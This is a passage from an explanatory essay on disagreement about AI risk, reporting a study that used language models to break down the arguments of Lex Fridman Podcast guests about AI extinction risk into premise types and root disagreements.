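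The argument about people working with machines is weaker when applied to intelligence than to size. A machine and a person together must be larger than the machine alone, but they are not necessarily more intelligent. A weak chess player who overruled a strong program's moves would make the pair play worse than the program alone.

The comparison is least fair to the objection about consciousness. "Larger than life" is only a figure of speech, whereas many people think understanding is part of the literal meaning of "intelligent". They could be right about the word, but the common definitions of AGI don't require understanding.

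### Where people really part over AI risk

Accusations of bad motives would matter less if the two sides' stated reasons explained their disagreement. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) analysed the reasons guests gave on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a series of long interviews, many with AI researchers and technology executives. The first version, from December 2025, covered 463 episodes. The figures below come from a later version, for which they extracted 1,943 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI.

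The researchers had two language models work independently and a third compare their answers and make the final decision. The models broke each guest's argument into premises, including unstated ones the conclusion needed. They then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones on the same topic and looked for the root of each disagreement, a conflict that didn't result from an earlier one. For existential risk, they found such conflicts in 7,477 pairs.

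| Type of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Making AI better also makes it safer | 29% | 40% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will arrive gradually | 11% | 26% |
| Factual | No complex software has ever stayed free of bugs | 39% | 19% |
| Evaluative | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof | 17% | 11% |
| Definitional | Claims that nobody can test are speculation, not science | 5% | 4% |

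People who disagreed about extinction differed unusually often over how AI works and what will happen, and less often over present facts or values. If disagreements were spread evenly over the premises, the last two columns would match. Definitions were rarely the source of disagreement, but these arguments were about danger. Definitions matter most to whether human-level AI is feasible, which very few guests discussed.

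Truong and colleagues' catalogue of arguments about existential risk gives a rough idea of how common appeals to motive were, although they did not count these separately. Of the 106 pessimistic arguments, six were accusations of complacency or denial. Of the 87 optimistic ones, two attributed the fear of AI to fiction and culture, one attributed it to the status anxiety of prominent men in science, and one compared it to religious belief. That makes ten out of 193, although the influence of fiction is a cause rather than a motive, and the comparison with religion is mainly a complaint about missing evidence.

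The pessimists argued that denial leads researchers and institutions to take too few precautions, which makes a catastrophe more likely. This is not a genetic fallacy, because what people are willing to believe affects what they do. The optimists, by contrast, argued that the fear comes from status anxiety and treated that as a reason to discount the danger, without showing that the danger is small.

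Three questions underlay the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy: whether AI will improve gradually enough for people to add safeguards, whether well-behaved AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether humanity would get a second chance after a serious failure. None of these questions is about motives. Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, called fears of extinction religious speculation, but his reasons were that they are untestable and self-contradictory, and the strength of those criticisms doesn't depend on whether the fears are religious.

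The method has limits. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found nothing invented, but on existential risk the two language models placed the same conflict at the same point in only 60 per cent of cases. Guests on a friendly podcast may also accuse their opponents less often than people do elsewhere. Most importantly, the study covers only the reasons people gave. Someone whose real motive was fear or pride could still give a causal argument, which others could test without knowing the motive.
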